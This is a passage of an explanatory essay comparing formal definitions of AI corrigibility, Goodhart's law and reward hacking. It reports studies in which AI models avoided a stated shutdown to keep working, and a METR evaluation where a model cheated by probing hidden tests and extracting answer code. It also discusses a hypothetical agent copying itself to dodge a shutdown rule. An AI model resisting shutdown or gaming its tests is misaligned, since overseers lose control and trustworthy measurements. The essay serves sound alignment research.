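1. Suppose that, given what the human knows, shutting the system down would be better. A vigilant human asks, an obedient system shuts down, and the human gets the value of a shutdown.
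2. In all other cases, the human expects at least as much from leaving things as they are as from a shutdown.
3. So on average the human does at least as well as with a shutdown, which is worth at least 0 because the system is cautious.

In a weaker version of the definition, the system only has to obey in the cases that actually arise. Suppose a system has cut the cable to its off switch, but its user is always better off letting it run and never asks it to stop. The system is weakly instructable because it has never ignored a request, but it fails the full definition because it would keep running if the user did ask it to stop.

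Utility indifference guarantees only the weak version, and only under several assumptions. The human must remain vigilant when the agent is indifferent, shutting down must never be harmful, each instruction must have some chance of being given, and the agent must still be able to obey regardless of its earlier actions. The last assumption is necessary because an indifferent agent has no reason to preserve that ability.

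Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, proposed in 2016, does better. The agent maximizes

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)],

where R_N is its normal reward and R_S its reward for shutdown behaviour. It prepares for both instructions but ignores any effect it might have on which one it gets. In the 2015 example, the software that halts heavy machinery costs the agent 1 unit in normal operation. With the feature, the agent now expects 99 + 0 = 99, and without it 100 − 1,000 = −900, so it includes the feature. It also has no reason to build an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails. Supposing that nobody asks for shutdown doesn't change how the coin lands, so normal operation is worth 5 with or without the arm. The agent still has no incentive to tell the human what they need to know, so vigilance remains an assumption.

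Turner suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible systems because such systems do not get in their way, whatever they turn out to want. He called this non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt test for it by supposing that the human's values change, and their behaviour changes as a result, and asking whether the human would still do at least as well as if the system were shut down. They prove that a system passes this test for every change that leaves the human vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

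A system can benefit people without meeting the definition. For example, a chatbot might trick a user into asking for the opposite of what they need, work out what they need, and then do the opposite of what they asked. It would stop exactly when it should. But if the user's values changed and they simply wanted the chatbot to do as they said, they would be better off without it.

The definition still permits some manipulation. A system might cure cancer and also talk people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result is good enough that a vigilant human would let it continue. It might even manipulate people into being vigilant. Carey and Everitt point out that the 2015 paper was partly about intentions, since it says the agent should not *attempt* to deceive, whereas their definition is about behaviour and its consequences. This makes their definition easier to test,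 but whether a system meets it also depends on the particular human, so the same chatbot might be instructable by an engineer and not by a child.

The definition is also hard to apply. Vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the human, so a programmer imposing them directly would need the human's true utility function. Anyone who had that function could build a system that maximizes it, whereas corrigibility is supposed to help when the programmers got the function wrong.

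### Behaviour and motive

In his shorter version of the shutdown problem, Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out Thornley's argument that such an agent is hard to design. The argument generalizes the problem with a fixed reward for shutting down. An agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers to shut down will try to cause one.

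Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent has transitive preferences, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and meets a few similar conditions. One is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has manipulated the button. Thorstad thinks some natural solutions give up this condition. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street but drops it when asked. People ordinarily say the dog has one preference when nobody asks and another when somebody does.

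*Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2025 paper by the economist Rubi Hudson, defines corrigibility as a property of goals. A proper update is a change to the agent's goal that arrives through an approved channel, and a shutdown is one kind of update. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions are the same whether proper updates can change the goal or the goal is certain to persist.

The paper then turns an ordinary goal into a corrigible one. Suppose a task is worth 10 to an agent, unplugging the off switch costs 1, and a human will try to stop the task once it starts. The agent can also simply ignore stop requests, at no cost. The transformation makes the agent care only about its immediate reward, and sets that reward to the total it would expect under the old goal if it ignored requests. It then adds a small bonus, here 0.1, for accepting them:

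| Choice | Value under the old goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and ignore requests | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task and accept requests | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch and ignore requests | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch and accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

An agent with the old goal ignores the human, while an agent with the new goal does the same task but lets the human stop it. The agent gets its reward before the consequences of its actions, so it loses nothing if the human stops it. In a small simulated world, agents trained this way usually disabled an unauthorized shutdown signal and accepted an authorized one. Agents trained in four other ways almost never did this.

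The method relies on the assumption that unplugging the switch has a downside for the agent, which the paper acknowledges in a footnote. The definition has a similar gap. Suppose a robot cares only about its next reward, which it gets for scrap copper, and it cuts the cable to its off switch for the copper. It would do the same if nobody could ever change its goal, so its goal is corrigible under the definition. Carey and Everitt would call the robot disobedient, because a request would no longer shut it down. Their verdict fits the informal notion, which requires the agent to repair safety measures, whatever its reason for breaking them.

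The paper lets the agent reject updates to itself and to every agent it creates, and penalizes it for creating agents that are not corrigible. Someone has to specify which actions count as creating one. The paper also leaves vigilance and caution to whatever goal the programmers start with.

### Ranked values

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, AAAI workshop, 2026) claims to give the first complete formal solution. Nayebi first argues that an agent maximizing a single stream of reward cannot satisfy all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment. Such an agent fails when it can shut itself down, can rewire its own reward to get much more of it, and is mistakenly given positive rewards in states that people consider catastrophic.

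Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate values, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent still combines them in one weighted sum, but the weights are so unequal that no success at the task can make up for acting without approval. He proves that the best policy is then always to propose an action and wait, even when the human is imperfectly rational. He also bounds how often the agent fails if it has learned these values with small errors.

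The agent's most important value rewards waiting, so the proof that it waits is not surprising. It cooperates however poor the human's judgment is, which is closer to the 2015 notion than the off-switch game was. But it also needs permission before each action, even from a toddler, which may make it less useful.

For agents that act repeatedly, Nayebi defines corrigibility by four conditions. The agent shuts down when either it or the human chooses shutdown. It never disables, hides or presses the switch, and never weakens human control more than doing nothing would. Every agent it creates meets the same conditions. Within these limits, the original agent pursues its task. Nayebi makes "human control" exact with a number between 0 and 1 that rises with each risky action. The designers decide how risky each action is.

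He also proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit implies the other. An agent that always waits for approval can do harm if the human approves harmful actions, and an agent that ignores its off switch can do good. Carey and Everitt's result does not contradict this, because their definition includes a vigilant human and a harmless shutdown.

If an agent can be any program, no method can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever violate the four conditions. Such a method would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

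### Corrigibility as giving people power

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks it is a mistake to define corrigibility by collecting requirements. He compares it to growing an animal's organs separately and sewing them together. He points out that an agent indifferent to its shutdown button might still kill everyone with a bioweapon, because people can interfere with its plans in other ways. In 2024 he proposed a single idea instead, that a corrigible agent works to give its principal, the person it serves, the power to correct it.

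To make this exact, he first measures power:

power = E[value of the outcome if she acts on her own values] − E[value of the outcome if she acts on random values].

Both terms measure the outcome by her own values. In Harms's example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time, so her dinner is worth 44.5 on average. If she ordered according to random values instead, each dish would be equally likely and dinner would be worth 13.3 on average. Her power over dinner is the difference, about 31. If the servants always brought what she ordered, her power would be nearly 57. If they instead read her face and brought her favourite dish whatever she ordered, she would always get pizza but her power would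 be 0, which seems right because her orders would make no difference.

Harms measures an AI system's corrigibility by multiplying two quantities. The first is how much the system increases the principal's power, compared with doing nothing. The second is how similar, on a scale from 0 to 1, the principal's values are to what they would have been if the system had done nothing. The second quantity is supposed to prevent brainwashing.

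Harms said at the time that his measure almost certainly does not capture what he means by corrigibility. For example, it does not cover warning the principal of a problem they have not foreseen. It also discourages the system from teaching anyone philosophy, since that might change their values, and may reward the system for making them forget what they learned. Under a version that gives every moment of the principal's life equal weight, the system might refuse to shut down because the principal could want its help later.

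One reader objected that the measure would also stop the system from protecting its principal. Suppose a propagandist is about to change the principal's values. If the system prevents this, those values end up further from what they would have been without the system, so its score falls, apparently even if the principal asked for protection. Harms agreed and added that the system could not even give the principal general tools for resisting manipulation, and in the extreme case might do the propagandist's work itself. He suggested comparing the system with one that does nothing for only a moment. A person's values hardly change in a minute, so the system could then build the principal a fortress if they asked for one.

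In 2025 Harms found a worse flaw, which we can see with a simplified Alice. She is as likely to love pizza and hate broccoli as the reverse. She values what she loves at 1, what she hates at −1, and a burnt-down kitchen at −10, and she always orders what she loves. Servants who follow her orders give her a power of 1, because dinner is worth 1 if she orders according to her own values and 0 on average if she orders according to random values.

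Now suppose that the servants also read her face. If her face and her order disagree, they bring what she ordered, and if they agree, they burn down the kitchen. In Harms's formula, the face shows the random values in both terms:

1. When she orders on her own values, the order matches the random face half the time and the kitchen burns. Otherwise she gets what she loves. The average is (−10 + 1)/2 = −4.5.
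2. When she orders on the random values, order and face always agree and the kitchen always burns, which is worth −10.
3. Her power is −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5.

By this measure, the arsonists give Alice more than five times as much power as the obedient servants. But the real Alice's face and order always agree, so with the arsonists she never gets dinner. A powerful AI system that maximized the formula would have a reason to ruin the world for its principal. Neither Harms nor the researchers who read his work had noticed this. He now thinks the formula should serve only as a cautionary tale, though he still considers corrigibility a promising goal.

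### Stating when the agent should stop

Thorstad changes Thornley's three conditions differently. He asks for an agent that shuts down on request in stated circumstances C, does not try to prevent such requests in C, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He replaces the button with any kind of request. He also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because it might be good for an agent to encourage one when its own actions would lead to disaster.

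In the arguments Thorstad examines, C consists of the cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. People often answer worries about AI by saying that we could switch a dangerous system off, and others reply that it would resist. That reply works only if systems are likely to resist in those cases, and Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is much weaker than people suppose.

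Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and kept working in 88 to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they said this instruction took priority over any other. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once they were told exactly how to shut themselves down.

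Thorstad points out that nothing harmful was at stake in this task, and that most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model. These are reasonable objections to treating the study as evidence about catastrophes. They are less reassuring about corrigibility in general, since the informal concept includes cooperation when little is at stake.

Specifying when an agent must stop makes the problem clearer, but giving the agent that specification as a rule would be risky. If it has to stop only when its actions would lead to catastrophe, it must judge whether they would, and people most need to stop it when that judgment is wrong. A safer rule would make it stop in many more cases, which brings back most of the difficulty.

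### Five test cases

The definitions can be compared on five cases. "Silent" means that a definition does not settle the matter.

| Definition | A stop request in mid-task | Building a successor | Persuading the human not to ask | A third party manipulates the human | A shutdown that does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 requirements plus a sixth | Stops | Successor must obey stop commands | No incentive to do it | Silent | Stops, as its shutdown goal specifies |
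| Shutdown instructability | Stops | Subagents must stop too | Allowed if the human still asks when they should | Must keep the human vigilant | Stops, but should have avoided the situation |
| Thornley's conditions | Stops | Silent | Forbidden | Silent | Stops |
| Corrigible goals | No motive to resist the update | Only the extended version covers it | No motive to do it in order to avoid updates | Depends on what counts as a proper update | No motive to resist the update |
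| Ranked values | Stops | Must meet the same conditions | Lying forbidden | Silent | Stops |
| Harms's measure | Depends on how much later wishes count | Silent | Penalized if it changes the human's values | Penalizes protection | Silent |
| Stated circumstances | Stops in those circumstances | Silent | Forbidden in those circumstances | Silent | Depends on the circumstances |

The informal notion of corrigibility clearly requires an agent to stop when asked to in mid-task, so a definition that lets it continue to serve its principal's later wishes is wrong.

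The informal notion just as clearly covers successors, but the shorter definitions omit them. An agent could copy itself to another computer, shut down promptly when someone pressed the button, and still meet Thornley's conditions as written while the copy carried on with the task.

Persuasion is a harder case. Suppose an operator mistakes steam for smoke and reaches for the shutdown button, and the agent truthfully tells them it is steam. Thornley's conditions rule this out if the agent speaks in order to prevent a press. Carey and Everitt's definition allows it, since the operator still asks for shutdown when they should. The informal notion forbids manipulation and deception but not honest information, so it agrees with Carey and Everitt's definition here. It doesn't specify when a truthful but carefully chosen account becomes manipulation, and none of the formal definitions settles this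 to everyone's satisfaction either.

If a third party deceives the owner into thinking a dangerous system is safe, the owner may never ask it to stop. Shutdown instructability requires the system to correct the owner's mistake, and the informal demand to preserve people's ability to shut it down supports this. If the third party instead convinces the owner that a harmless system is dangerous, the owner will ask for an unnecessary shutdown. An instructable system obeys, and so does a corrigible one on the 2015 account, because it cooperates with whatever its makers regard as a correction. The informal notion leaves open whether the system may first try to expose the third party.

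The last case might involve a system that runs an electricity network, where shutting it down abruptly would black out hospitals. Under Carey and Everitt's definition, the system is at fault even before anyone asks it to shut down, because it should not have let itself become so hard to switch off safely. Nayebi's proof that his agent benefits people assumes that shutdown is harmless. The informal concept requires the system to cooperate, but leaves open whether that means shutting down at once or spending an hour handing the network over to human operators.

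## When a definition becomes a target for optimization

Five test cases can show that a definition of corrigibility fails somewhere, but they are little help in predicting what would happen if developers trained an AI system to score as highly as possible on that definition. Training searches a huge number of possible behaviours and favours those that score best, whether or not they are corrigible. Carnap's requirement that an explicatum fit most cases was enough for zoologists because they used *Piscis* only to classify existing animals.

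Suppose someone has a measure for picking out good plans, and it is right about 999 plans in every 1,000. The remaining plan is harmful but scores higher than any good one. Someone who picks a plan at random gets a harmful one 0.1% of the time. Someone who looks at every plan and picks the one with the highest score always gets a harmful one. Between these extremes, the risk depends on how many plans they compare. If they draw k plans at random and take the one that scores best, they avoid harm only if all k are good, so the chance of harm is 1 − 0.999ᵏ:

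| Plans compared | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a harmful plan | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |

The measure is equally accurate in every column, and only the amount of searching changes. It also matters which plans the measure gets wrong. If it instead gave the lowest score to one good plan in 1,000, it would be wrong just as often, but the best-scoring plan would always be good. Harms's formula had the dangerous kind of error, since it scored the servants who burned down the kitchen higher than those who brought dinner.

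### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in 1975, when he wrote that statistical patterns usually break down once someone relies on them "for control purposes". Goodhart's law, as people now usually state it, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

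In the regressional form, the score is the true value plus random error, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. If the values and the errors both follow a bell curve centered at 0 with the same spread, an item that scores 4 has a true value of 2 on average. This effect occurs with any inexact measure, but it is fairly mild, because items with higher scores are still better on average.

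The extremal form is worse. A relationship that holds in ordinary conditions may fail in extreme ones, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The harmful plans in the example result from this kind of failure, because the score is a good guide except among the highest-scoring plans.

In the causal form, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who changes the grades in the register raises the measure of learning, but nobody learns more. The adversarial form involves other people with goals of their own. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it.

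The damage from optimizing an imperfect measure depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves this for a simple statistical setting and distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. If very large errors are much rarer than very large true values, further optimization keeps increasing the true value, a case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls benign. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency, and some imperfect measures are safe to optimize.

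### When a proxy cannot mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimizing an imperfect reward function, or proxy, is certain to be safe. They call a proxy and the true reward function hackable if some policy has a higher value than another under the proxy but a lower value under the true reward function. Otherwise, the two functions are unhackable, and no change of policy that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

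Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each cleaned room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less to the owner.

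The first proxy is safe only while the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean a room. One policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, 0.5 to 0.4, although the second has the higher true reward, 1.4 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly meaning some policy together with all those whose probabilities differ from it only slightly. On such a set, a proxy that ranks any policies differently from the true reward is hackable, unless one of the two gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem, because the set of those policies also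 contains an open set.

By contrast, they found that a finite set of policies always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by adding a condition that excludes a degenerate case. It also proves a similar theorem for agents that have the right reward but a wrong model of the world. Large sets of policies almost always contain two whose order under the model is the reverse of their true order, and finite sets no longer guarantee safety.

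These theorems show that a bad comparison exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is "arguably too strict". A dishwashing robot might have some policy that washes no dishes and solves climate change. That policy makes the proxy hackable, even though the robot's failure to find it would not be a practical concern. In Carnap's terms, their concept is exact and fruitful, but it includes cases that people would not call reward hacking.

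*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to the informal idea. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward when people follow that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward, such as those about dishwashers, but someone has to choose the base policy.

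Experiments show that the problem also arises in practice, though not always. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and others, who built proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models trained to score well on a learned model of human judgment. As they were optimized further for that score, the true quality of their answers eventually fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that "true quality" in that study was itself the score of another model, which stood in for human judges.

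In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that optimizes almost any fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, whereas an extremely capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and gives good results.

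Skalse and colleagues mention quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, among the alternatives to maximizing reward. A quantilizer compromises between random choice and a full search by picking at random from the best-scoring options, say the top 10%. In the first example, harmful plans are 0.1% of all plans, so they are 1% of the top tenth, and the risk is 1% instead of 100% under a full search. However, a quantilizer usually misses the best of the good plans.

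### Definitions that survive a search

One can look for a better definition instead of limiting the search. John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) argues that AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want, needs definitions that hold up however hard a system optimizes for them. Wentworth calls such a definition the "True Name" of a concept. He contrasts it with the targets in a story about a Soviet nail factory, which made tiny, useless nails when rewarded for the number of nails and heavy lumps of steel when rewarded for weight.

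His example of success is a device that engineers worry is leaking secrets through stray radio signals. Requiring zero correlation between the signals and the secrets wouldn't be enough, because uncorrelated signals can still reveal a lot. For example, if a secret number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the signal is its square, the correlation is zero. Yet a signal of 0 reveals the number, and a signal of 1 narrows it to two possibilities. If the engineers instead require zero mutual information, no adversary, however clever, can learn anything about the secrets from the signals.

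One reader objected that nobody can achieve this. Gravity makes any two things affect each other slightly, and no finite set of measurements can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that small errors do little harm if they are small everywhere. Suppose a proxy is never off by more than 1 point:

1. The option with the highest proxy score has a true value at most 1 point below that score.
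2. The option that is really best has a proxy score at most 1 point below its true value.
3. The first option's proxy score is at least as high as the second's, so its true value is at most 2 points below the best possible.

Carnap's standard, that a definition match the informal concept in most cases, is not enough when the definition is being maximized. Maximizing a proxy is safe if it is slightly wrong about every option, but may not be if it is badly wrong about even one. Wentworth's reply is mathematically sound, but it requires a limit on the error in every situation a search could reach, including ones nobody has observed.

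Another reader showed that even the right quantity can mislead someone who applies it too narrowly. Suppose the secret is one bit, the device's electricity use follows a coin toss, and its radio signal shows whether the secret matches the toss. Neither the electricity use nor the radio signal alone has any mutual information with the secret, but together they reveal it. The engineers have to apply the definition to everything the adversary can observe, and the definition does not specify what that includes.

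Others doubted that the concepts people care about have such definitions. One asked what the True Name of a crab would be, or of a ghost. Wentworth thinks that concepts usually look messy before someone finds the right formulation. He points out that the value of a nail seems complicated, yet competitive markets and sellers' reputations produce good nails, and economists can describe both in simple mathematics. A critic answered that markets do this only while factory owners are not too clever, and a very capable AI system would be too clever. Past success in defining heat and information gives some reason to hope for a definition of agency, but those are cases where people succeeded, and agency may not have a clear definition.

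### Formulas and examples

In his work on corrigibility, Max Harms thought it more important to find a simple, coherent concept that people can point to than to write an exact measure and train an AI system on it. He warned that people with explicit metrics tend to overlook better concepts nearby. Someone who has a formula for corrigibility may spend years repairing it when the idea behind it was slightly wrong from the start. He still valued formulas for testing ideas in small, artificial situations, and used his own that way.

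Without a formula, the obvious way to point to a concept is with examples. People could label thousands of actions as corrigible or not and train a system on the labels. Wentworth begins his argument with this method and identifies two problems. First, labelers make mistakes, so training rewards whatever looks good to them. He compares the result to food that is arranged for a photograph but awkward to eat. Second, even if every label is right, the system may learn a goal that matches the labels only in situations like those in training. Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, since their theorems cover objectives learned from data as well as those written by hand.

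Examples therefore don't avoid the problem, though they do avoid committing to one researcher's formula and may carry information that nobody knows how to put into words. But people can look for errors in a formula by calculation. Harms found the kitchen fire on paper, before anyone had built a system that used his formula. When a concept is stored in a neural network, people have to find its errors by testing the system.

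Both worries assume that the system will search for whatever scores highest. Turner would question this, because he now thinks that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal. If he is right, a bad definition does less damage in a trained system than in an ideal maximizer, but it still does some, because training selects for high scores.

### Premise, training target and measuring instrument

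How closely a definition must fit a concept depends on what people use the definition for. If they use it in a theorem about everything that falls under it, it must include every case of the concept. The conclusion that no method solves the halting problem depends on every method being Turing-computable, but it would still hold if the definition also admitted some procedures that nobody could follow. If the theorem is that something falling under the definition exists, the definition must include only cases of the concept. Holtman's proof that an agent can satisfy the 2015 requirements doesn't show that a corrigible agent is possible unless every agent that satisfies them is corrigible. Theorems about most cases, such as those about POWER, also need a sensible way of counting cases.

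A training target needs more, because an error in either direction can matter and a search may find even extremely rare errors. The target must have no large errors anywhere the system can reach, or people have to limit the search.

A kitchen thermometer that fails at 1,000 degrees is still a good kitchen thermometer, so Carnap's "most cases" is about the right standard for a measuring instrument. That standard is too weak when the thing being measured can act on the measurement.

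This happened in June 2026 to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to find this number for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

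| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three treatments have a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

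METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Other benchmark results and the long-term trend led it to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR's informal concept, what a model can do on its own, had not changed, and its definition had worked for models that cheated less. The word "completes" became ambiguous only when a model found many ways to pass a test without doing the task.

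In 2022, Gao and his co-authors thought the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. METR now worries about its measure of cheating as well. It says a large drop in apparent cheating by future models could be a reason for more concern, because the models may have learned to avoid detection.
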